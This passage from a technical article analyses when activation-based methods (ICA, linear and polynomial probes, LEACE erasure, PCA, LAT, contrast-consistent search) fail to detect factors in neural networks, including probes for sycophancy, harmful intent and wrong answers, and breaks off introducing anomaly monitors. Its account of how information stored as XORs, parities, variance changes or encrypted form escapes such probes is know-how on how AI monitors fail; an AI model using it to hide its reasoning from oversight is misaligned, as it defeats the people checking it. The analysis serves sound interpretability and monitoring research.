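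The n² for k = 4 is easy to understand from a method that Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, analyse. In the notation used here, it computes the matrix

M = E[(‖x‖² − (n − 1)) x xᵀ] − 3I

(This is the matrix behind FOBI, which works here because only one direction has any excess kurtosis.) If we multiply it out, M is zero in every Gaussian direction and equals the excess kurtosis of A along v, so its leading eigenvector is v. With N samples, however, the random error in M is roughly n/√N. To see the kurtosis above this error we need

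N > (n / kurtosis)²

up to constants and logarithms, which is of order n² when the kurtosis is a fixed number such as −2.

### What the lower bounds assume

Nobody has proved that a cleverer algorithm couldn't manage with fewer samples. Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, describe such proofs as currently out of reach. Theorists instead show that particular large classes of algorithms fail.

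One class, statistical query algorithms, never sees individual samples. These algorithms choose bounded functions and receive each function's average over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, show that for any such function and most directions v, the average is almost the same as it would be for pure Gaussian data. If A matches the first m moments of a Gaussian, the algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about n^(−m/4). Estimating an average that precisely takes about n^(m/2) samples. The result needs no other assumption about A, and it extends to hidden subspaces.

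The sum-of-squares bound by Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues covers a broader class of algorithms, which replace the search for v with a convex optimisation problem. For any small ε, these algorithms fail with fewer than n^((1−ε)k/2) samples unless the optimisation problem becomes too large to solve in polynomial time. The spectral method needs almost exactly this many samples. The proof assumes that the higher moments of A do not grow too quickly and that A is not too concentrated on a few values.

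These bounds have one exception. If A takes only discrete values, as in all three examples in the table, methods based on lattice reduction can find v from about n samples, however many moments match. These methods rely on exact arithmetic relations between the samples, which a little noise in A destroys, so they are unlikely to help with real activations.

Recent work has also weakened the general case for trusting lower bounds of this kind. The low-degree conjecture is, roughly, that if no low-degree polynomial of the data can detect a signal, then no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm can either. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that allows somewhat longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard one. Mao's counterexample is artificial and uses error-correcting codes. *Low-Degree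 Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural one, in which a small share of the points lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Low-degree polynomials can't detect these points, but a simple algorithm can, by checking whether a few points are nearly linearly dependent.

None of these results gives a faster algorithm for NGCA, and Jia and Vijayaraghavan say researchers still believe the problem is hard. There is separate evidence of hardness when A is one of certain mixtures of Gaussians, because an efficient algorithm would also solve a problem that cryptographers assume is hard. So n^(k/2) is a well-supported estimate of what efficient, noise-tolerant methods need, but it hasn't been proved for all of them.

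### Why heavy tails help

The figure of 17 million samples is for a direction with modest kurtosis. A direction with very heavy tails should take far fewer samples to find, by the formula N > (n / kurtosis)².

Mao and Wein study a factor that is zero most of the time and active on a fraction ρ of the samples, with a positive or negative sign. When scaled to variance one, its active values are ±1/√ρ and its excess kurtosis is 1/ρ − 3. They prove that their spectral method finds the direction once N is well above (nρ)², provided N is also well above n. With 4,096 coordinates, (nρ)² is 17 million for a factor that is always active, 168,000 for one active on 10% of samples, and 1,700 for one active on 1%. In the last case the binding requirement is the other one, that N be well above 4,096. (At ρ = 1/3 the kurtosis is zero, and we are back at the example with k = 6.)

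We hardly need an algorithm to find factors that are even rarer. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates is about 4,096, give or take 90. A factor with ρ = 0.1% adds about 1,000 to the squared length when it is active, so the samples where it is active are the longest vectors in the collection.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect to show that matching many moments is not enough to make a direction hard to detect. Its example is a distribution that matches the first m Gaussian moments but, with probability close to n^(−m/4), takes a value slightly above n^(1/4). A test for unusually long vectors then needs only about n^(m/4) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This does not contradict the bounds for low-degree polynomials, which give n^(k/2) divided by the chi-squared distance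 χ². A distribution with such tails has a very large χ², which makes the bound weak.

This is encouraging for anyone looking for rare factors in a language model, but only if the factor accounts for most of the variance along its direction. Suppose a factor active on 1% of inputs accounts for only a tenth of that variance, and the rest is Gaussian noise. The noise multiplies the excess kurtosis by 0.1², reducing it from 97 to about 1, and the estimated number of samples needed rises back to roughly 18 million.

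### How FastICA and gradient descent compare

Most people use algorithms other than the spectral methods. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) compared how many samples FastICA and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used to train neural networks, need to find one non-Gaussian direction. They were motivated by image recognition, where the filters in a network's first layer resemble the directions that ICA finds in image patches. In the networks they trained, those filters formed just as the kurtosis of the layer's outputs rose sharply.

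Their whitened synthetic data had a ±1 variable plus noise along v and Gaussian noise in every other direction. With n² samples, FastICA's estimate stayed about as close to v as a random direction would be. With slightly more than n³ samples, progress was slow and erratic, and with n⁴ samples FastICA found v within a few steps. They also proved that about n⁴ samples are needed for the first step to succeed.

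The fourth power follows from the FastICA update, which cubes the weight on each source and multiplies it by the kurtosis. A random starting direction has a weight of about 1/√n on v, so the useful part of the first step has size n^(−3/2). With exact averages this would be enough, because the Gaussian directions have zero kurtosis and contribute nothing. With N samples, each of the n coordinates has a random error of about 1/√N, for a total of √(n/N). The useful part exceeds this error only when N is greater than n⁴.

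SGD that uses each sample once needs fewer samples than FastICA, about n³. Smoothing the objective, by averaging it over directions some distance from the current one, reduces this to n². That works if the measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, but not with the measures that FastICA normally uses. For n = 4,096, FastICA needs about 281 trillion samples, plain SGD about 69 billion and smoothed SGD about 17 million. Auddy and Yuan instead give FastICA a better starting direction, which needs only about n² samples.

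The problem can be easier on real data than this. On patches of ImageNet photographs, FastICA got stuck when given 2n samples but made progress from the start when given 2n². Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly non-Gaussian images are, although they could not measure this precisely.

They did rule out one explanation, that FastICA was using the third moment. Its usual measures of non-Gaussianity are symmetric, so they cannot detect odd moments. When the researchers constructed a variable with a clear third moment but no excess kurtosis, FastICA found no signal. A yes/no factor that is true for about 21% of inputs also has a clear third moment and no excess kurtosis. It should be among the easiest factors to find by the count in the table, with k = 3, but someone who ran FastICA with its standard settings might well miss it.

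## When is a linear probe blind to a factor?

A linear probe trained on labels for a factor fails completely when the average activation is the same whether the factor is present or absent. This condition doesn't involve the factor's correlation with other factors, so a labelled probe avoids the problem that covariance has in ICA.

### Covariance with the label

Let x be the activation and let z be a label that is 1 when the factor is present, which happens on a fraction p of inputs, and 0 otherwise. The covariance of a coordinate x_i with the label is

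Cov(x_i, z) = p(1 − p)(E[x_i | z = 1] − E[x_i | z = 0])

where E[x_i | z = 1] is the average over the inputs on which the factor is present. So every coordinate has zero covariance with the label exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes fail exactly when the class means are equal. In that case, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, which gives every input the same score. This holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess under cross-entropy, the class means must be equal.

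If the class means are equal, no linear probe w·x + b can do better than a constant score under a convex loss. Replacing each activation with the mean of its class cannot increase the probe's expected loss, because the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). When the class means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same score.

For the converse, start from the best constant guess, with w = 0 and b chosen so that the predicted probability is p. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to w at that point is

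E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z)

If Cov(x, z) is not zero, moving w a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear probe.

The second half of the proof covers logistic regression, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy. Its weights depend on more than means and covariances, but whether the best weights are all zero depends only on the covariances with the label. The same result holds with squared error for a numerical label, such as a score for tone.

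"Blind" here refers to the probe's training loss, and other measures can give a different result. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when a factor is absent, and when the factor is present, the coordinate is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The rare large values cancel the common small ones, so both class means are 0 and logistic regression returns a constant. Yet the coordinate on its own has an AUC of 0.9.

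### Linearly stored factors

Now suppose that the activation is an additive mixture, x = As, whose sources are uncorrelated. Suppose also that A has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If the label is the source s_j itself, then

Cov(x, s_j) = Σ a_i Cov(s_i, s_j) = a_j Var(s_j)

where a_i is the ith column of A and the sum runs over i. All the other terms vanish because the sources are uncorrelated. A column of zeros would break the full-rank condition, so a_j is not zero, and neither is the variance of a factor that varies at all. The covariance with the label is therefore never zero, and a labelled linear probe is never blind to a factor stored this way.

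The derivation holds even if the sources are dependent or Gaussian, including when one source determines another. The labels give the direction a_j directly, so there is no rotation left to find.

The probe can recover s_j exactly. Full column rank guarantees that some w satisfies w·a_j = 1 and w·a_i = 0 for every other column, so w·x = s_j. Least squares will find such a w because its error is zero, the smallest possible.

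The earlier pair of tone, s, and emotional charge, t = s² − 1, makes a good test because tone determines charge. Suppose a model stores them in two coordinates:

x₁ = s + t
x₂ = s − t

The variance of t is 2, so the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with t are 2 and −2. The least-squares probe for charge is (x₁ − x₂)/2, which equals t, and the probe for tone is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals s. Both probes recover their factors exactly, even though the factors are dependent.

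The result holds under several changes to the set-up. If the sources are correlated, Cov(x, s_j) is a weighted sum of columns in which a_j still has a nonzero weight, so full column rank ensures that the sum is nonzero. The same argument applies to a yes/no label for whether s_j is above some threshold. Noise unrelated to the label makes the probe less accurate but doesn't change the covariance. But a model that stores more factors than it has dimensions cannot satisfy the full-rank condition, and a probe may then read a factor poorly even though its covariance with the activations is nonzero.

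### A good probe for the wrong factor

Suppose a team has labels only for tone and trains the probe (x₁ + x₂)/2. The probe's score is s, which does not help predict charge linearly.

We call a message highly charged if s is above 1 or below −1, which is true of about 32% of messages. The tone score has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for this label, because positive and negative scores are equally common among charged messages and among calm ones. The team can detect charge by changing only the labels. If it relabels its messages for charge and trains another linear probe on the same activations, it gets (x₁ − x₂)/2, which has an AUC of 1.

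Someone who knows how the two factors are related can pick out the highly charged messages perfectly from the square of the tone score, even without new labels. If tone and charge were independent, no function of the tone score would help identify those messages.

The situation is worse if the model never gives charge a direction of its own. Suppose it stores only tone, so that x = s a₁. Then

Cov(x, t) = a₁ E[s³] = 0

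and even a linear probe with labels for charge is blind, although the activation determines charge exactly. A linear probe can read tone but cannot square it.

### XOR

Consider yes/no questions that a language model has answered. Let b₁ be +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and let b₂ record the model's answer in the same way. Suppose the model stores both factors linearly, x = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, and that each factor has as many yeses as noes. The model's answer is wrong when exactly one of the two is yes, so wrongness is the XOR of the two stored factors.

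| True answer | Model's answer | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a₁ + a₂ | Right |
| No | No | −a₁ − a₂ | Right |
| Yes | No | a₁ − a₂ | Wrong |
| No | Yes | −a₁ + a₂ | Wrong |

The two activations for wrong answers are exact opposites, and so are the two for right answers. Balance makes the members of each pair equally common, so both class means are zero. Any linear score is then spread symmetrically around the same point in both classes, which gives it an AUC of 0.5. (If half the answers are wrong, a straight boundary can still get 75% of them right by cutting off one of the four corners. Logistic regression does not choose that boundary, because a constant has a lower cross-entropy loss.)

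One linear probe can recover the true answer perfectly and another can recover the model's answer perfectly, but no linear probe can detect whether the two answers agree. Multiplying the two probes' scores does detect this, because b₁b₂ is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong. A quadratic probe can compute this product, because each score is a weighted sum of coordinates, and the product of two such sums is a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates.

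The correlation between the two stored factors makes no difference here. If the model is right 95% of the time, b₁ and b₂ have a correlation of 0.9. As long as both remain balanced, the class means are still zero and the linear probe is still blind. What matters is the covariance of each factor with the product:

Cov(b₁, b₁b₂) = E[b₂] − E[b₁]E[b₁b₂]

Suppose the true answers are balanced but the model answers yes 90% of the time. Then E[b₂] is 0.8, and so is the covariance. A model that nearly always answers yes is usually wrong when the true answer is no, so a linear probe trained to detect wrong answers would do quite well on this collection using only the true answer. It would fail on a collection where the model's answers were also balanced.

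A model might also compute the XOR and store it along a third direction, where a linear probe would find it. The algebra doesn't determine how often language models do this, so it has to be measured.

Converting linear scores to probabilities can also reveal an XOR. For example, a four-class linear classifier can learn to sort the activations in the table into the four corners. Adding its probabilities for the two corners where the answer is wrong then gives the probability of a wrong answer. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that even when no linear probe can predict a yes/no attribute from the activations, a multiclass linear classifier trained on them for another task can leak that attribute through its outputs. The paper also bounds the leakage when the other task has only two classes.

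### A factor that changes only the spread

A factor may also change the variance of the activations without changing their mean. Suppose the activations along some direction v are Gaussian with mean 0, with variance 1 when the factor is absent and 4 when it is present, and the classes are otherwise identical. Both distributions are symmetric about the same mean, so every linear score has an AUC of 0.5.

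The squared projection onto v does better. Write the projection as g₀ for an input without the factor and 2g₁ for an input with it, where g₀ and g₁ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The AUC is the probability that 4g₁² is larger than g₀², or equivalently that |g₀| < 2|g₁|. Plotted against each other, g₁ and g₀ form a perfectly round cloud, so every angle is equally likely. The condition holds when the angle from the g₁ axis is less than arctan 2, which is about 63 degrees out of a possible 90. Therefore

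AUC = (2/π) arctan 2 ≈ 0.70

This is well above chance but not very good, since many inputs from the wider distribution still have projections near zero. If the factor has the same effect along several independent directions, summing the squared projections raises the AUC to 0.80 with two directions and 0.98 with ten. A linear probe's AUC stays at 0.5 for any number of directions.

### Linear erasure

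One way to look for such information in a real model is to delete everything a linear probe could use and then train a nonlinear probe on what remains. LEACE is a method for making that deletion, as well as the name of the paper that proved the theorem. For a yes/no label, let k be the vector of covariances between the activation and the label, and let w = C⁻¹k be the weights of the least-squares probe. The edited activation is

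r(x) = x − k · w·(x − E[x]) / (w·k)

The edit takes the probe's score, measured from its average, divides it by w·k, and subtracts that multiple of k from the activation. The covariance of the edited activation with the label is k − k(w·k)/(w·k) = 0, so no linear probe can now predict the label better than a constant. Belrose and colleagues prove that, among all edits that remove this covariance by multiplying x by a matrix and adding a constant vector, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

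LEACE also removes few dimensions. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, an early language model, it removed 17 dimensions. An older method removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly readable. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the linear information rather than merely containing it.

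In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) studied what linear erasure leaves behind in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations from the middle layer of each model and used labels for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response. After applying LEACE, they trained a small neural network to predict the label. They then also removed the two directions along which the variances of the two classes differed most, and trained a new network. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples.

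| Label | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After also removing two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.560 | 0.693 | 0.563 |
| Gender | 0.539 | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| Safety | 0.510 | 0.732 | 0.625 |

For sycophancy, nearly all the signal left after LEACE lay in two directions with unequal spread, much as in the example. In Mistral-7B, removing these directions after LEACE reduced the network's accuracy from 0.920 to 0.551, the same as always guessing the larger class. But in four of the 13 models, LEACE alone had already reduced accuracy on sycophancy to that level. Much of the signal for gender and safety lay elsewhere, either in smaller differences of spread along other directions or in higher-order moments.

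Some of what remained may have been linear, because an edit fitted to one sample doesn't make the class means exactly equal in another. He and colleagues measured this effect on face photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90 on those, so most of the surviving information in that experiment was nonlinear.

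Both experiments first delete the signal that a linear probe would have used, so neither shows that a linear probe would miss sycophancy or safety in an unedited model. The activations encoded the same information in more than one form, and a linear probe could use only some of those forms.

### Quadratic, cubic and higher-degree probes

A quadratic probe is a linear probe with the products x_i x_j as extra inputs. More generally, a polynomial probe of degree k is a linear probe whose inputs are all the monomials up to degree k, meaning products of at most k coordinates with repeats allowed. The theorem therefore also applies with monomials in place of coordinates. A degree-k probe is blind exactly when the label is uncorrelated with every monomial up to degree k, or equivalently when the two classes have the same moments up to order k. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove this for every degree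 in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*.

A probe with degree-two features can detect the factor in both of the earlier examples. In the spread example, the average squared projection is 1 for one class and 4 for the other. In the XOR example, the average of b₁b₂ is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

To defeat a quadratic probe we can add an instruction to the yes/no questions. Let b₃ be +1 if the user asked for the truth and −1 if the user asked for a false answer. The model has followed the instruction when b₁b₂b₃ = +1. This is a three-way parity, which means that it depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Suppose the three factors are balanced and independent, and the model stores each of them linearly. Every monomial up to degree two in the activations is then a combination of terms such as b₁, b₁b₂ and b₁², and none of these has any covariance with the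 label:

E[b₁ · b₁b₂b₃] = E[b₂b₃] = 0
E[b₁b₂ · b₁b₂b₃] = E[b₃] = 0

The squares are always 1, so they carry no information. A quadratic probe can detect whether the answer was true and whether the user wanted a true answer, but not whether the model did as it was told. A cubic probe can detect this too, because it includes the product b₁b₂b₃. In general, no polynomial probe of degree less than k can detect a parity of k such factors.

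Raising the probe's degree soon becomes impractical. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,096 weights, a quadratic one adds about 8.4 million for products of pairs, and a cubic one adds another 11.5 billion for products of three. A neural network can represent some of these functions with far fewer weights, though training may not find them. We also couldn't be sure at any degree that we had caught everything. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, activations could hold a label in encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read.

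A strong network can still learn to tell classes apart when their means and covariances match. Quirke and Belrose edited image datasets so that every class had the same mean and covariance matrix, then trained image classifiers on them. Simple feedforward networks generally learned more slowly. Two modern architectures also did poorly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. This is probably because the edit transformed each class differently, which left information about the class in the higher-order moments. The result is therefore partly an artefact of the edit, but it shows that networks can learn to use such information.

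### Factors that are readable only within groups

The theorem applies to a particular collection of inputs, and a factor can have zero covariance with the activations over the whole collection but nonzero covariance within parts of it. Suppose harmful intent raises a coordinate in English prompts and lowers it by the same amount in French ones. If the two languages are equally common and harmful prompts are equally common in each, the effects cancel in the overall covariance. A linear probe trained on all the prompts is then blind to harmful intent, even though one trained only on the English prompts can detect it in English.

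He and colleagues study this problem for linear erasure and call it conditional leakage. Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A hospital might want to share a model's activations for these images so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated, with a pneumothorax in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

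They prove that linear erasure over the whole population cannot hide the tube within each diagnosis if the activations remain linearly useful for the diagnosis. Let q be the fraction of images with a pneumothorax, and use the subscripts 1 and 0 for images with and without one. The covariance of the activation x with the tube label z splits into three terms:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

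Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of x with z within each diagnosis, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the proportions of images with a tube, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean activations. Erasure makes the left side zero. The last term is not zero, because tubes are more common with a pneumothorax and the two means differ, which they must if a linear probe can still detect pneumothorax. The first two terms must therefore cancel the last, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero.

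For example, suppose a coordinate is calculated by starting with 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without, then subtracting 0.77 if there is a tube. Across the whole collection, its average is the same for images with a tube (0.88 − 0.77 = 0.11) and images without one (0.11). Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a tube always lowers it by 0.77.

After erasure, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the real X-rays used to fit LEACE. The researchers then trained attackers that were also given the diagnosis and tested them on new images, comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. The better of a neural network and logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606, down from 0.822.

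Part of that 0.606 comes from fitting the edit on different images. When they fitted it on the images they released, logistic regression reached only 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The linear leakage that the theorem requires was therefore present but small here, and most of what the stronger attacker found was nonlinear.

The erasure also hurt pneumothorax detection, which it was supposed to leave intact. A linear probe's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the activations, but much of it was no longer linearly readable. Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis kept the linear probe's AUC at 0.865, and the stronger attacker could still detect the tube about as well as after the first erasure, with an AUC of 0.767.

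Nonlinear probes can also miss conditional leakage. He and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coin tosses, W and Z, and an activation that stores only their XOR. The activation is independent of Z, so no probe can predict Z from it better than chance, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

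## What do PCA and other methods without labels miss?

A labelled probe finds a factor through the covariance between the activations and the label. A method without labels has to rely on another quantity that the factor is supposed to affect, such as the variance of the activations, the difference between two versions of a prompt, or how unusual an input looks. If the factor barely affects that quantity, the method can miss it even when a labelled probe would find it easily.

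### A rare factor

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first two are Gaussian with variances 9 and 4. The third is Gaussian noise with variance 1, plus 5 whenever some factor is active, which happens on 1% of inputs. All three coordinates are independent. The variance of the third is

1 + 5² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 1.25

so PCA ranks it last. A researcher who kept only the first two components would retain 91% of the variance and lose the factor completely, because neither component carries any information about it.

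ICA does better here. The noise reduces the factor's excess kurtosis from about 95 to about 3.7, but that of the other two coordinates is zero, so ICA can still distinguish the factor.

The task is easiest for a probe trained with labels, which puts all its weight on the third coordinate because only that coordinate covaries with the label. Its AUC is 0.9998, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between the two scores is Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 2. With a threshold of 3, the probe flags 97.7% of the positives and 0.13% of the negatives.

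| Method | What it compares | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Coordinate with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance | 9 | 4 | 1.25 |
| ICA | Excess kurtosis | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Labelled probe | Covariance with the label | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

PCA misses the factor in this example because it is rare and contributes little variance. The three coordinates are independent, so there is no dependence for covariance to overlook. If the factor were active on half of the inputs, the variance of its coordinate would be 7.25 and PCA would rank it second. If it stayed rare but the other two coordinates had variance 1, PCA would rank it first.

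ICA doesn't always do better than PCA. If the factor were active on about 21% of inputs, its kurtosis would be zero, so ICA couldn't use kurtosis to find it. PCA would still rank it second, because its variance would be 5.2.

The example also favors ICA because it has only three dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates and a kurtosis of 3.7, ICA would need about 1.2 million activations for an efficient search, according to the earlier estimate of (n / kurtosis)². A labelled probe needs far fewer. If the other coordinates have variance one, the difference between the class means, estimated from 164 positive examples and many negatives, gives a probe with an AUC of about 0.99.

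### A factor that PCA finds and a linear probe does not

Suppose we replace the rare factor with one that is present on half of the inputs and changes only the spread of the third coordinate. The coordinate's mean is always 0, but its variance is 1 when the factor is absent and 25 when it is present. Its overall variance is 13, so it becomes the first principal component. Every linear probe is at chance, as in the earlier example of unequal spread.

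PCA finds the direction but doesn't show how to detect the factor from it. The sign of the projection onto the component doesn't indicate whether the factor is present, but the projection's absolute value does, with an AUC of (2/π) arctan 5, or about 0.87.

### PCA of differences between prompts

In a language model, the directions with the most variance may reflect topic or style instead of the concept a researcher cares about. One remedy is to take pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept and subtract one prompt's activation from the other's, which cancels what the prompts share. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced such a method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), which uses the first principal component of the differences as the direction for a concept such as honesty.

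There is a catch in how PCA treats these differences. Write the difference for pair i as

d_i = δ + e_i

where δ is the average effect of the concept and e_i is everything else that differs between the two prompts. PCA starts by subtracting the mean, which here is δ, the very thing we want. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the ideal case in which every difference equals the same vector. The differences then have no variance at all, so the first component is undefined.

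For functions such as honesty, LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version with random signs. The mean is then zero, and the covariance matrix becomes

Σ + δδᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the e_i. The sign changes turn a difference in means into variance, which PCA can detect. But δ still has to compete with the other differences. In the rare-factor example, suppose each pair consists of one prompt with the factor and one without, and the noise in the two prompts is independent. Subtraction doubles the noise variances to 18, 8 and 2. With the signs reversed at random, the factor's direction has variance 25 + 2 = 27 and comes first. If the factor had size 3 instead of 5, its direction would have variance 11 and PCA would choose the wrong one.

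If you know which prompt in each pair is the positive one, you can skip the sign changes and average the differences, which gives δ regardless of the other variances. This labelled method is usually called the difference of means. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes that researchers have often found that it recovers directions better than PCA.

The pairing also matters, because if the pairs are random, the covariance of the differences is exactly twice the covariance of the activations, and PCA returns the same components as it would without subtraction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of LAT with random pairs, although it also rescaled each difference to length one. The test used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of four layers, with 144 training texts per concept, half of them positive. The average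 AUCs for detecting a concept in new texts were as follows.

| Method | Uses labels to find the direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| LAT with random pairs | No | 0.712 |
| PCA of the positive texts | Only to select the texts | 0.652 |

A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of these concepts were easy to spot from the text itself, yet LAT and PCA did poorly. Both methods got substantially worse when Wu and colleagues added negative texts to the evaluation until about 1% of the texts were positive. The training texts were still half positive, however. In the rare-factor example, the concept is also rare in the data used to find the direction, which is harder for PCA.

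Im and Li compared the methods for steering, in which researchers add the direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. On corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, accuracy was 90% with the difference of means and 68% with PCA of the differences. Plots of the activations suggest this is because corrigible and non-corrigible answers differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the one PCA found. Unlike LAT, their version of PCA of differences has no sign changes, so these results are not an entirely fair test of LAT.

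### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an attempt to find out what a model knows without telling it, or the probe, the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed turning each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe followed by a squashing function gives each statement a probability p of being true. Training minimises

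(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where x⁺ is the statement ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the one ending in "No". The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also have a very low loss. To prevent CCS from finding such a probe, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", then divides each group by its standard deviation. The two groups now have equal means, so by the theorem on class means no linear probe can distinguish them.

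Subtracting the means removes the linear trace of the ending, but not the linear trace of its XOR with something else. Let a be +1 if the statement ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let t be +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The statement is true when at = +1, so the quantity CCS is looking for is itself an XOR. Now add an irrelevant variable d, also +1 or −1, and suppose the activation is

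x = a·u + t·v + d·w + at·r + ad·q

where u, v, w, r and q are directions. If t and d are balanced, subtracting the means removes only a·u. The terms in t and d are the same for both statements in a pair, so they cancel when we subtract one activation from the other. Leaving out the rescaling, the difference is

2t·r + 2d·q

The first term gives the correct answer and the second gives the irrelevant variable. If r and q are at right angles and t and d are independent, PCA of these differences finds whichever of r and q is longer. CCS does not favor r either, because a probe along q also gives opposite scores to the two statements in every pair and can reach an equally low loss.

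In the Google DeepMind study *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a more general version of this. For any yes/no property of the questions, some probe whose answers follow that property has the lowest possible CCS loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent the property or that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

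In the first, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both prompts in a pair got the same word. On the original prompts, the methods without labels predicted sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA of the differences, and a method that sorts the differences into two clusters, separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy. Whether a CCS probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

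Because both prompts in a pair contained the same word, anything in the activations that depended on the word alone would have cancelled in the difference between them. The differences could depend on the word only if the activations contained a term like ad·q, the XOR of the word and the ending. Chinchilla must therefore have stored such a term, and in this experiment it was more prominent than the one for sentiment. The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks later tested how often language models store XORs of unrelated variables.

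A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion about the review from a character called Alice, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final answer, which is again an XOR. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model represented what Alice believed. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

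In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her opinion about the text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while PCA remained accurate. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

One response is to remove the distraction before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts the means within each one. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", d is constant within a cluster, so the subtraction removes ad·q along with a·u and leaves at·r. But if the clusters happen to correspond to the correct answers, the subtraction removes at·r for the same reason, and that is the term we want to keep. Without labels, we can't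 guarantee that the clusters will match the distraction rather than the answers.

### Mahalanobis distance

Some monitors don't look for any particular factor. They learn what ordinary activations look like and flag whatever is far from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

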